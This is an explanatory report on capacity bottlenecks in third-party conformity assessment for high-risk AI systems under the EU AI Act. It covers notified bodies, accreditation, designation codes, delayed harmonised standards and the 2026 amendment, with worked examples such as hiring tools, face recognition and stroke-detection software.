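# Bottlenecks in third-party conformity assessment capacity for high-risk AI systems

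## What conformity assessment is and who may carry it out

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications and AI components in surgical robots. Before a company may sell such a system in the EU, it must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. In many cases the company may do the assessment itself, a procedure called internal control. In others, an outside assessor authorised by a member state must do it.

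Legislators can set the date from which a product needs a certificate, but they have much less control over when competent people will be available to issue it. An assessor has to recruit staff who understand both machine learning and product law, prove their competence to a public authority and wait for its decision. The authority also needs qualified staff to judge the application. Under the AI Act, member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities responsible for the Act, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of those appointments, found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reported delays in designating both the authorities and the assessors, as well as a lack of technical standards. Partly for these reasons, the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in *Regulation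 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and called the 2026 amendment below.

### The European product-safety model

The AI Act regulates software with a method that the EU has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body, describe this method in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Its current version, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008 and divides the work among legislators, standards organisations and manufacturers.

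Legislation sets the essential requirements, which state what a product has to achieve. The AI Act, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards organisations then write the technical detail, specifying what to measure, how to test it and what to record. Once the Commission cites such a text in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't has to build its own case that it meets those requirements, and its assessor has to judge that case without agreed criteria.

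Most of the standards for high-risk AI systems are still missing. The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025. It made the request in May 2023 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one standard had appeared by the time of the update, on quality management systems (the documented procedures by which a company controls design, testing and monitoring). The rest were still in development.

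The 2008 framework offers eight basic conformity assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Under Module A the manufacturer checks its own product, while under Module H an outside body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system. Each product law uses the modules that suit the risks it covers. The AI Act has two procedures of its own. Annex VI sets out internal control, and Annex VII sets out an outside examination of the quality management system and the technical documentation. For AI inside a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in that product's law, with the AI requirements added, so that the product does not go through two separate assessments.

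Jacobs and colleagues compared the Act with the product laws and found that several of the borrowed modules do not require an audit of the quality management system, although that audit is central to the Act's own procedures. Their analysis predates the 2026 amendment, which requires an assessment of the quality management system for AI in regulated products too. This closes much of the gap but gives assessors more work.

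At the end of the process, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility, and affixes the CE mark. The company applies the mark itself even when an outside assessor has issued the certificate. The mark allows the product to be sold throughout the single market.

### The chain of trust

The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. It tests the system, writes the documentation and runs the quality management system. If it needs an outside assessor under Annex VII, it may choose any authorised one, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor called the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

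The outside assessor is a notified body, so called because a member state has notified the Commission of its authorisation. It is typically a private company that checks the provider's evidence. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, part of the Commission's online edition of the law, lists the conditions a notified body must meet. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not take on consultancy that conflicts with its independence, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state bears the liability. It also needs permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. It may subcontract work, but it must have enough expertise in-house to judge what the subcontractor does. The people who carry out assessments may not be directly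 involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk systems, which narrows an already small pool of assessors.

The national accreditation body checks the assessor. Each member state has one, a non-profit organisation with public authority. Accreditation is its formal confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial under a set standard. The standard differs for testing laboratories, inspection bodies, auditors of management systems and certifiers of products. For Annex VII assessments, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the product-certification standard, EN ISO/IEC 17065, because the assessor examines the technical documentation as well as the management system. Accreditation is the usual proof of competence, but under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 29*, an applicant without a certificate may submit other documentary evidence.

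A public body called the notifying authority assesses, authorises and monitors notified bodies. Authorising one for a defined scope is called designation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 28* allows a member state to delegate the assessment and monitoring to the accreditation body. The people who decide on an application must not be the ones who assessed it, and the authority needs enough staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law. Germany plans to use its existing authorities by default. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that this agency, which already authorises assessors of radio equipment, will also authorise assessors of AI in that equipment, and that the authorities for other products will do the same for theirs.

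The Commission must give each notified body an identification number and publish a list of the bodies and the activities each may carry out, according to DATUREX's *Art. 35 AI Act*. It can also investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. If the member state fails to act against an unfit body, the Commission may itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 37*.

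The provider pays the notified body, which in turn pays fees for its accreditation. Under the 2026 amendment, the provider still pays the notified body directly even where the Commission is responsible for the assessment and must entrust it to notified bodies acting on its behalf. The Commission has this responsibility for certain high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the reliance on private assessors under contract to the companies they assess.

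Delays at one stage also hold up the next. An authority without AI expertise is poorly placed to designate assessors, and a provider cannot engage an assessor until an authority has designated it.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6* contains two definitions of a high-risk system, one based on products and one based on uses.

To meet the product definition, a system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product must require third-party assessment under that law. The 2026 amendment defines "safety component" more precisely, as a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

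Section A of Annex I includes medical devices, lifts, toys and radio equipment, for which the AI requirements form part of the product's own assessment. Section B includes vehicles, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. The EU is to write corresponding requirements into the sector rules for Section B products, so these products fall outside the system of AI Act notified bodies.

An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This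 exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The Act prescribes internal control for seven of the eight Annex III areas, so high-risk status alone does not make a notified body mandatory. The Bundesnetzagentur overstates the requirement when it says that a notified body must take part whenever a system is high-risk.

The substantive requirements are broadly the same on both routes. The European Commission sums them up as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The full list adds risk management, automatic logging, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the provider also needs a quality management system. For a CV-sorting tool this means, roughly, that:

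- the provider has identified foreseeable harms, such as discrimination, and reduced them;
- the training and test data represent the applicants whom the tool will rank;
- the documentation and logs allow someone else to reconstruct how the tool works and what it did;
- the employer receives usable instructions, and a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking;
- the tool stays accurate under realistic conditions and resists tampering.

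Checking all this takes statistics, software engineering, security and law. Few people have mastered all four, so an assessment will usually need a team.

### The dates

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Older guides still give the previous dates of August 2026 and August 2027. The rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, as originally scheduled, so would-be assessors can already apply to become notified bodies. From the beginning of December 2026, they have 12 months before the first high-risk date and 20 months before the second.

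A system already on the market before those dates comes under the rules only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider may go on selling further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Some of the demand for assessments will therefore arrive later, as providers redesign their products.

### Bodies, scope and hours

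People who complain that Europe has too few notified bodies may mean any of three problems, and solving one can leave the others unsolved.

There may be too few designated bodies, because too few organisations apply or because applications are processed slowly. The remedies would then be administrative: more staff at the notifying authorities and accreditation bodies, and less duplicate paperwork. The 2026 amendment addresses duplicate paperwork by allowing a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for one.

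Some kinds of AI system can have too few authorised assessors even when there are many notified bodies, because each body may assess only the kinds of system that its designation covers. The 2026 amendment defines these kinds by codes, and a designation combines them. Eleven codes refer to the product laws in Annex I Section A, three to biometric systems (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition), and eight to underlying technologies, such as the processing of images, text or audio. A body with the codes for remote biometric identification and image processing could assess a system that recognises faces on camera footage, but not one that infers emotions from recorded speech, which would need a different biometric code and the code for audio. Authorising more bodies for toys would not help the maker of the speech system. The quicker remedy is to widen an existing body's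 designation, provided it can recruit the missing specialists.

Expert hours also limit capacity. A body may hold every code it needs but employ only two people able to do the work. Its throughput, the number of assessments it completes in a year, is roughly its experts' available hours divided by the hours one assessment takes. To use invented figures, two experts with 1,500 working hours each can complete ten assessments a year if each assessment takes 300 hours. If one of them leaves to join a newly designated competitor, Europe gains a notified body but still completes ten assessments, so more designations do not solve the problem. Solving it takes training, better pay or recruitment from outside the field, or fewer hours per case through clearer standards and better documentation from providers. EU legislators recognised the problem in the Cyber Resilience Act, the 2024 law on the security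 of digital products. One of its recitals, reproduced by Springlex, recommends training led by member states to supply skilled staff, including for notified bodies.

The three shortages also differ in how easily an outsider can detect them. The law requires the Commission's public list to show which bodies exist and what each may assess, but not how many qualified people each employs or how far ahead they are booked.

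## Which AI systems need an outside assessor

Demand for notified bodies under the AI Act comes from two groups: biometric systems, and AI in products that already need a certificate under their own safety law. Most other high-risk uses never reach an outside assessor. Article 43 of the Act does the sorting, and the European Parliament and Council rewrote its part on products in the 2026 amendment. A provider can work through the rules in this order:

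1. If the AI belongs to a product under a Section B law, such as a car or (since July 2026) a machine, Article 43 does not apply. The sector's own rules govern the assessment.
2. If the AI is itself a Section A product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment because of risks to health and safety, the provider follows the procedure in that product law. This holds even if Annex III also lists the system's use.
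3. If neither case applies and Annex III does not list the use, or the system qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
4. If the use falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which run from critical infrastructure to justice, the provider uses internal control.
5. If the system is biometric (point 1 of Annex III), the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The latter are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. Without them, an outside assessor has to examine the system.

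### A hiring tool

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment. It can't use the exemption for minor tasks, because scoring people on their personal characteristics is profiling. The provider therefore uses internal control. It checks its own quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical documentation, confirms that its development and monitoring match that documentation, and signs the declaration of conformity, and nobody issues a certificate. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, internal control also has no equivalent of the periodic audits that follow a notified body's approval, so the quality management system is assessed only once.

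Late standards do not change this, though they make the provider's work harder because it has to decide for itself, without agreed criteria, how much testing for discrimination is enough. It also doesn't matter whether the provider built the underlying general-purpose model, because the Commission's responsibility for assessing such systems before sale covers only those that need a third party anyway.

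Hiring, exam-grading and credit-scoring systems therefore add nothing to the notified bodies' workload, however many there are. The Commission can change this under Article 43(6), which empowers it to move systems under points 2 to 8 to the notified-body procedure. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity, so a shortage of assessors is a legal reason to leave assessment to the providers.

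Some Annex III systems need an outside assessor because they are also medical devices. For example, Annex III lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. That listing alone would require only internal control, but if the software is also a medical device that needs a notified body, the amended Article 43 requires its provider to follow the medical device procedure.

### A face-recognition system

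Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras and software that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned supporters. It also covers systems that use biometric data to infer emotions or sort people into sensitive categories. It does not cover verification, where a system only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored image. Much commercial face recognition is verification and so creates no demand for assessors.

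The stadium vendor must use a notified body in any of these situations:

- neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist;
- harmonised standards exist, but the vendor has applied none of them or only part;
- common specifications exist, but the vendor has not applied them;
- the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body examines only the restricted part.

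The vendor currently needs a notified body, however good its product is, because the standards are not yet available. This holds even if it tests more thoroughly than any future standard will demand. Once the standards are available, a vendor that follows them in full can do without a notified body.

For police, immigration and asylum customers, the market surveillance authority (normally the national data protection authority) replaces the notified body. This rule applies only to biometric systems that need an outside assessment. A tool that helps police evaluate the reliability of evidence falls under point 6 of Annex III and goes through internal control, like the hiring tool. A vendor of police face recognition that fully applied harmonised standards could also choose internal control.

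Having data protection authorities assess police systems reduces the notified bodies' caseload, but not the need for people who can test face recognition. The authorities will have to find those people in the same labour market as the notified bodies. A vendor that sells to both stadiums and police forces may have to satisfy a private assessor and a public one.

### Where the standards stand

The number of biometric vendors that need a notified body in December 2027 depends largely on JTC 21, the committee in which CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards. A European Commission timeline gives a further deadline of August 2026, which the committee met for one standard.

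That standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became a harmonised standard under the AI Act on 14 October, when the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 took effect. The Commission announced the citation in the Official Journal five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

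The provider of a biometric system such as face recognition still needs a notified body even if it follows EN 18286. The standard covers the provider's organisation, which Article 17 of the Act regulates, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a wider suite. Under Article 43, the provider can use internal control instead only once standards or common specifications cover the requirements for the system itself in Articles 8 to 15: risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

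The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a technical or organisational measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. Its catalogue entry lists 7 May 2026 as the start of the draft's enquiry, more than eight months after the due date. National members and stakeholders comment and vote at this stage. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, which seems achievable because EN 18286 took eight to nine months from the start of its enquiry to adoption.

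The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews the substance of each published standard against the Act before citing it. For EN 18286 this took about three months from adoption. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited in mid-April 2027, less than eight months before the rules for biometric systems apply. The vendor would also need all the other standards by then, and enough time to design, test and document a product against them.

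CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a standard that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote that normally follows. The committee then addresses any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts immediately after publication. Skipping the vote saves months, but the first version may contain known defects. If the Commission found such a defect serious, it could cite the standard with a restriction, and assessment of the restricted part would return to notified bodies.

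The Commission could adopt common specifications without waiting for the committee. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council listed both common specifications and standards among the support that had come late.

This makes demand hard to predict for a company thinking of becoming a notified body for biometrics. If the standards are still incomplete in December 2027, every new biometric system within the Act's scope will need an outside assessment. If they are then completed by, say, the summer of 2028, much of that demand may disappear just as the company finishes training its staff. Some vendors will probably still pay for a certificate the law doesn't require, because their customers want one.

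### A diagnostic imaging product

Software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans is itself a medical device. EU device law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and diagnostic software normally belongs in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class III if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or higher need a notified body, with few exceptions. The software therefore meets the Act's product definition of high risk, and its manufacturer follows the device procedure with the AI requirements added.

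The stroke software needs a notified body whether or not any AI standard exists. Late standards make the assessment longer but don't change who carries it out.

The amendment also settled how much of the AI Act's own procedure the notified body must apply. The Commission had proposed adding an assessment of the quality management system and deleting the provisions on examining the technical documentation and testing the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some products could then pass based on their maker's procedures, without anyone outside examining the AI. Parliament and Council kept those provisions and added both the quality-system assessment and the surveillance that follows it. Each product in this group therefore creates recurring work as well as an initial assessment, but the manufacturer can include the AI procedures in the quality management system that device law already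 requires.

Custom-made devices, which a manufacturer makes to a written prescription for one patient, show how closely the AI Act depends on the product laws. Except for class III implants, they need no notified body, even when their risk is high. The Act's product definition of high-risk AI covers only products that must have a third-party assessment, so AI in the other custom-made devices isn't high-risk under that definition. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. It probably has little effect on the number of assessments.

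### Products whose makers can opt out

Some product laws, such as those covering toys and certain boats, let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. It is unclear whether such a product is "required to undergo" a third-party assessment, and the answer determines whether the AI in it is high-risk.

On a literal reading, a product is not high-risk if its manufacturer can lawfully opt out of third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues prefer a wider reading. Article 43 sets a condition for using the opt-out with high-risk AI, and that condition would be pointless if every product with an opt-out fell outside the high-risk category. They conclude that a product should be classified as though its manufacturer had applied no standards. This makes the high-risk group significantly larger.

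The later text of the amendment supports their analysis. Under that text, classifying a product as high-risk does not take away the manufacturer's option to rely on harmonised standards, which implies that a high-risk product can have that option. The manufacturer may still use the option only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements, as well as the standards for the product. Without AI standards, a toy maker that has followed every toy standard would still need a notified body for a toy with an AI safety component.

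However, under one new sentence, manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system" if the product law does not require one. Taken alone, this would let the toy maker self-assess even without AI standards. Read with the condition a few lines earlier, it more likely means that manufacturers who have met the condition keep the opt-out even if their product includes high-risk AI. The Commission could clarify this in the guidelines on the overlap between the Act and the product laws, which it must publish by 1 August 2027. Until then, toy and boat makers cannot be sure whether to book an assessor.

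### What the 2026 amendment removed or postponed

Machinery was the largest category to leave the system. The European Parliament and Council moved it to Section B so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping regulations. The corresponding AI requirements in machinery law are to apply by 2 August 2028.

Some of these assessments will still be required. The Machinery Regulation has its own list of machines that always need third-party assessment, which, as Jacobs and colleagues note, includes machinery in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. An industrial robot that learns when to stop for a nearby worker will still go to a notified body, but one authorised under machinery law. The move reduces the load on the AI Act's designation system more than it reduces the demand for experts, since somebody still has to understand the learning component.

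The narrower definition of "safety component" removes demand more completely. Lift software that shortens waiting times by predicting where passengers will call from only improves the service, so it is no longer a candidate for high-risk status, but software that keeps the doors open when it detects a person in the doorway still is. The definition does not affect the stroke software, which is a product in its own right. The product route covers both products and components, but only components have to meet the new definition.

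A separate exclusion applies to radio equipment. A manufacturer of a wireless device may need a certificate from a notified body because the device's transmitter does not follow the harmonised standards on radio spectrum. Under the original text, this could make an AI safety component in the device high-risk, even though the certificate had nothing to do with the AI. Under the amendment, a third-party assessment no longer counts if the product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. EU radio law always lets manufacturers assess compliance with the health and safety requirements themselves, so the exclusion probably covers most radio equipment.

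Other demand is only postponed, because product models already on the market stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that sells one scanner on 1 August 2028 may keep selling identical scanners for years without an AI assessment, while a competitor that launches a day later needs one. This gives companies a reason to launch products before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

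Software changes often, so the exemption should end sooner for AI systems than it would for products such as pressure vessels. The Act's recitals treat a "significant change" as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which obliges a provider to have an assessed system assessed again. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. A system that entered the market under the exemption has had no first assessment, so it has no documented list of planned changes. Its provider may therefore find it harder to argue that a routine retraining is insignificant. How authorities decide such cases will determine whether the postponed demand for assessments arrives gradually or mostly in the first two or three years.

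The delay for police face recognition ends on 2 August 2030, the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Market surveillance authorities could therefore have many older police and border systems to assess in the months before that date.

The amendment may also reduce the work in each assessment, though it would not change the number of products that need one. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirement in those cases.

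### The proposal to move medical devices

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill to revise the medical device laws, which would move medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) to Section B, as later happened with machinery. Medical devices are probably the largest source of AI assessments left in Section A, because diagnostic software is common, is a product in its own right and usually needs a notified body. The bill could therefore reduce demand for assessments under the AI Act more than the entire 2026 amendment.

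The European Parliament and Council did not adopt the idea in the amendment. They left both device laws in Section A, named them as examples of Section A laws in the recital on joint applications by assessors, and kept designation codes for them. Companies and assessors have to plan for both laws to stay in Section A unless the separate bill changes this.

The argument for the move is that the AI Act duplicates existing rules. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, describes this overlap as one of industry's main complaints and says it is particularly visible in heavily regulated sectors such as medical devices. A maker of stroke software already has to manage risks, document its design, run a quality management system and monitor the product after sale. From its point of view, the AI Act requires much of this again,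 with checks by an assessor who may need a second authorisation.

The argument against the move is that device law was not written with AI in mind. The amendment's recitals list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack as risks that the AI Act covers in addition to the product laws. An assessor can establish that stroke software performs well on average without checking whether it misses more strokes in one group of patients than in another. Whether the move would weaken protection depends on how fully the Commission then wrote requirements on these risks into device law. The Commission must do this for machinery by a set date, but Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for the other Section B laws, including those on vehicles.

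Even if the bill passed, the stroke software would still go to a medical device notified body for its ordinary certificate. That body would no longer need designation under the AI Act, and it would have fewer AI-specific points to check until the Commission added AI requirements to device law. While the bill is pending, the uncertainty may reduce assessment capacity, since notified bodies have less reason to hire machine-learning specialists for duties that could be withdrawn before they begin.

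### Published estimates

The most quoted figure comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which assumed that between 5 and 15% of AI applications would be high-risk and used that range to calculate the cost of the proposed law. The range was a planning assumption about a draft, not a count, and it can't be converted into a number of systems while the total number of AI applications is unknown.

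In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, applied the draft rules to 106 AI systems used in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could be anywhere from 18 to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment or product safety. The method is transparent, but the sample consists of uses inside companies and does not represent the products on the European market.

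An earlier survey by the same organisation and several partners asked 113 European AI start-ups about their own products. About a third expected their products to be classed as high-risk, twice the top of the Commission's range. Start-ups worried about regulation were probably more likely to answer, and a founder reading a draft law can easily get the classification wrong. But start-ups may in fact build more medical and hiring software than established companies.

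All three estimates predate the final Act's exemption for minor tasks and the 2026 amendment. Both changes should lower the share. Better classification rules would help settle the doubtful cases, but the Commission's guidelines on the subject were still a draft in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

A more basic problem is that none of the three separates systems that need an outside assessor from those that don't. The mapping by Jacobs and colleagues shows which categories of product require a third party, but it does not count the products in them. The need for assessors depends more on the mix of systems than on the total. If most high-risk systems are hiring, education and credit tools, Europe could have three times as many as the Commission assumed and still need hardly any more notified bodies. If a large share are diagnostic software, even the Commission's low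 figure could mean a lot of work for assessors.

A usable estimate would start with two narrower groups: biometric systems within point 1 of Annex III, and Section A products in which AI performs a safety function or is itself the product. It would leave out models that stay on the market unchanged and add repeat assessments after substantial modifications. It would also have to count certificates instead of systems, because one certificate can cover several versions of a product and one company may need several certificates.

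## How a company becomes an authorised assessor

Suppose a testing company in Copenhagen is already a notified body for lifts and toys. It now wants to assess the AI in those products and to start assessing face recognition for stadiums, which would be a new line of business. Under the AI Act, it needs an authority to apply to, proof of its competence and a designation that covers these kinds of AI. The Commission and the other member states then have a fixed period to object, which is the only step whose length the Act sets. A transitional rule may let the company start assessing the AI in lifts and toys early. It must complete the whole procedure before it can assess face recognition, even though the duties for biometric systems begin eight months before those for products.

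### An authority to apply to

Article 29, as reproduced by SpringLex, requires the company to apply in the member state where it is established, so it can't choose the quickest authority. This is no obstacle for a Danish company, because Denmark's law appointing its Agency for Digital Government took effect on 2 August 2025, the day of the deadline. But an Austrian company still had no authority to apply to in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI that tracks the appointments in each member state.

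On 17 June 2026 the institute counted nine member states that had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and none of these twelve had done more than propose a notifying authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither. Eighteen of the 27 states therefore had no formally appointed notifying authority more than ten months after the deadline.

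Germany's upper house then cleared the implementing act in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* by TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The act will bring the total to at least ten once it is in force. Before the act, the Bundesnetzagentur and the other product-law authorities were to fill the gap. That arrangement works better for a certifier of radio equipment than for a face-recognition laboratory, because no older product law covers biometric systems.

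The figure of eight states, which also circulates, is a count of national contact points. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included eight of the 27 in March 2026. Contact points are market surveillance authorities, so the figure doesn't show where an assessor can apply.

At most nine authorities were ready to work in June. The actual number may be lower, because parliament can name an agency in law long before the agency has hired anyone able to judge a laboratory that tests machine learning.

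The appointment took 12 months in Denmark, 14 in Italy and 17 in Finland, counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays elsewhere to disputes over the division of powers (as in France), slow legislation, and national politics (such as Germany's early election). Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, and it had not become law 18 months later. Germany's bill took five months to go from cabinet draft to clearance by the upper house. At that pace, a government that adopted a draft today would get its law through parliament in May 2027.

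The missing authorities delay applicants more than providers. A provider in Vienna can use a notified body from any member state. A large testing group can apply through a subsidiary in a country that has an authority, but a small specialised laboratory cannot. The Act allows assessors from outside the EU to act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements, which could add some capacity.

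Applicants may also have to work out which authority to apply to. Cyprus has given the task to one commissioner, while Finland has four notifying authorities and Slovenia five, divided by type of AI system. Hungary appointed its national accreditation authority, so an applicant there can deal with one organisation for both accreditation and designation.

### Accreditation

The company can start its accreditation before the notifying authority is ready, because the national accreditation bodies already exist. But they may not yet have a programme for the AI Act. To set one up, an accreditation body has to decide which standard applies and what an applicant's staff must know about each kind of AI. It also has to find assessors of its own who can judge whether the applicant's experts are competent to test a model. If the home country's accreditation body doesn't offer this accreditation, EU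 accreditation law lets the company apply to one in another member state.

The choice of standard rests on recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues found that neither the EU nor any member state had prescribed a standard for bodies that carry out the AI Act's own procedure, Annex VII. The network of national accreditation bodies, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), publishes a list of preferred standards instead, which is not legally binding. The preferences differ by procedure:

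| Procedure | EA's preferred standard | What the standard is for |
|---|---|---|
| Annex VII (biometric systems) | EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services |
| Most procedures in the product laws | EN ISO/IEC 17065 | The same |
| Several procedures based on full quality assurance (Module H), for example for some boats and radio equipment | EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, with added requirements on product knowledge | Auditing and certifying management systems |
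| Three other product procedures | EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Carrying out inspections |

Accreditation under 17065 shows that a body can decide whether a particular product meets its requirements. Accreditation under 17021-1 shows that a body can judge how a manufacturer runs its design and production. EA adds requirements from the inspection standard so that these auditors can also form a professional judgement about the product itself. EA's list dates from April 2025, before the amendment required a quality-system assessment for every high-risk AI product. Accreditation bodies will probably need to revisit what they ask of assessors on all these routes.

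The Danish company will need 17065 for face recognition. If it expands into radio equipment under Module H, it may also need 17021-1, which has separate requirements.

Under Article 32 of the Act, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standard is presumed to fulfil the conditions for notified bodies, but only as far as the standard covers them. EN ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of products as different as window frames and organic food, so it does not list what a face-recognition tester should know, and the accreditation programme has to supply that list.

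Companies often mention another standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Published in 2025, it adds AI-specific requirements to 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard. Accreditation under 42006 can help an applicant show that its auditors understand AI. It doesn't show that they can examine a system's technical documentation or test its accuracy, and it doesn't authorise anyone to issue certificates under the AI Act. It works best as a supplement for management-system assessment, especially where EA already prefers 17021-1. It may be more useful commercially, because a company can sell 42001 certification now and use the income to build a team.

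In the audit that follows, the accreditation body usually reads the applicant's procedures, interviews its experts and watches them carry out an assessment. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to accredit the applicant. EU law sets no time limit for the audit or the decision.

### Standards, trial cases and clients

The accreditation body, the applicant and its future clients can all end up waiting for one another.

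An accreditation body prefers to audit an applicant against finished criteria. Only the quality-management standard is available, so an auditor can check how the Danish company would examine a vendor's organisation but has no agreed criteria for how it would examine the accuracy or cybersecurity of the vendor's face recognition. The company can write its own test methods in the meantime, but the accreditation body then has to judge the methods as well as the people, and both organisations may have to redo the work once the standards appear.

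The company needs a system to assess before anyone can observe it carrying out an assessment. It can't issue an AI Act certificate for face recognition until it is designated, so it has to find a vendor willing to share its documentation and commit its engineers' time to a trial with no legal effect. A vendor with a finished product might agree in order to find the product's weaknesses early. Others will prefer to wait for the standards, which may let them avoid using a notified body.

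The company also has to show an auditor that it employs biometric specialists, so it must hire and pay them while demand is still uncertain. A large testing group can cover their salaries for a year or two, but a laboratory of ten people probably can't, even if its experts are better.

Some of these circular dependencies can be eased without waiting for the standards committee. An accreditation body could accept a trial assessment of an older or deliberately flawed system, then grant a narrow scope and extend it later. Member states could also offer cases from their regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments in which companies test AI before selling it. But the European Parliament and Council's amendment gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, only four months before the duties for biometric systems begin.

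### Choosing the codes

The company's application has to describe the activities, assessment procedures and types of AI for which it claims to be competent. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, along with any valid documents from its existing designations. Since the amendment, it must specify the types of AI with the codes in Annex XIV:

| Group | Codes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
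| Products | AIP 0102 to AIP 0112 | One code for each product law in Section A, such as toys (0102), lifts (0104) and medical devices (0111) |
| Biometric uses | AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| | AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| | AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| Technologies | AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| | AIH 0201 to AIH 0204 | Machine learning on structured data; signals and audio; text; images and video |
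| | AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
| | AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| | AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The product numbers start at 0102 because machinery, formerly the first entry, has left Section A.

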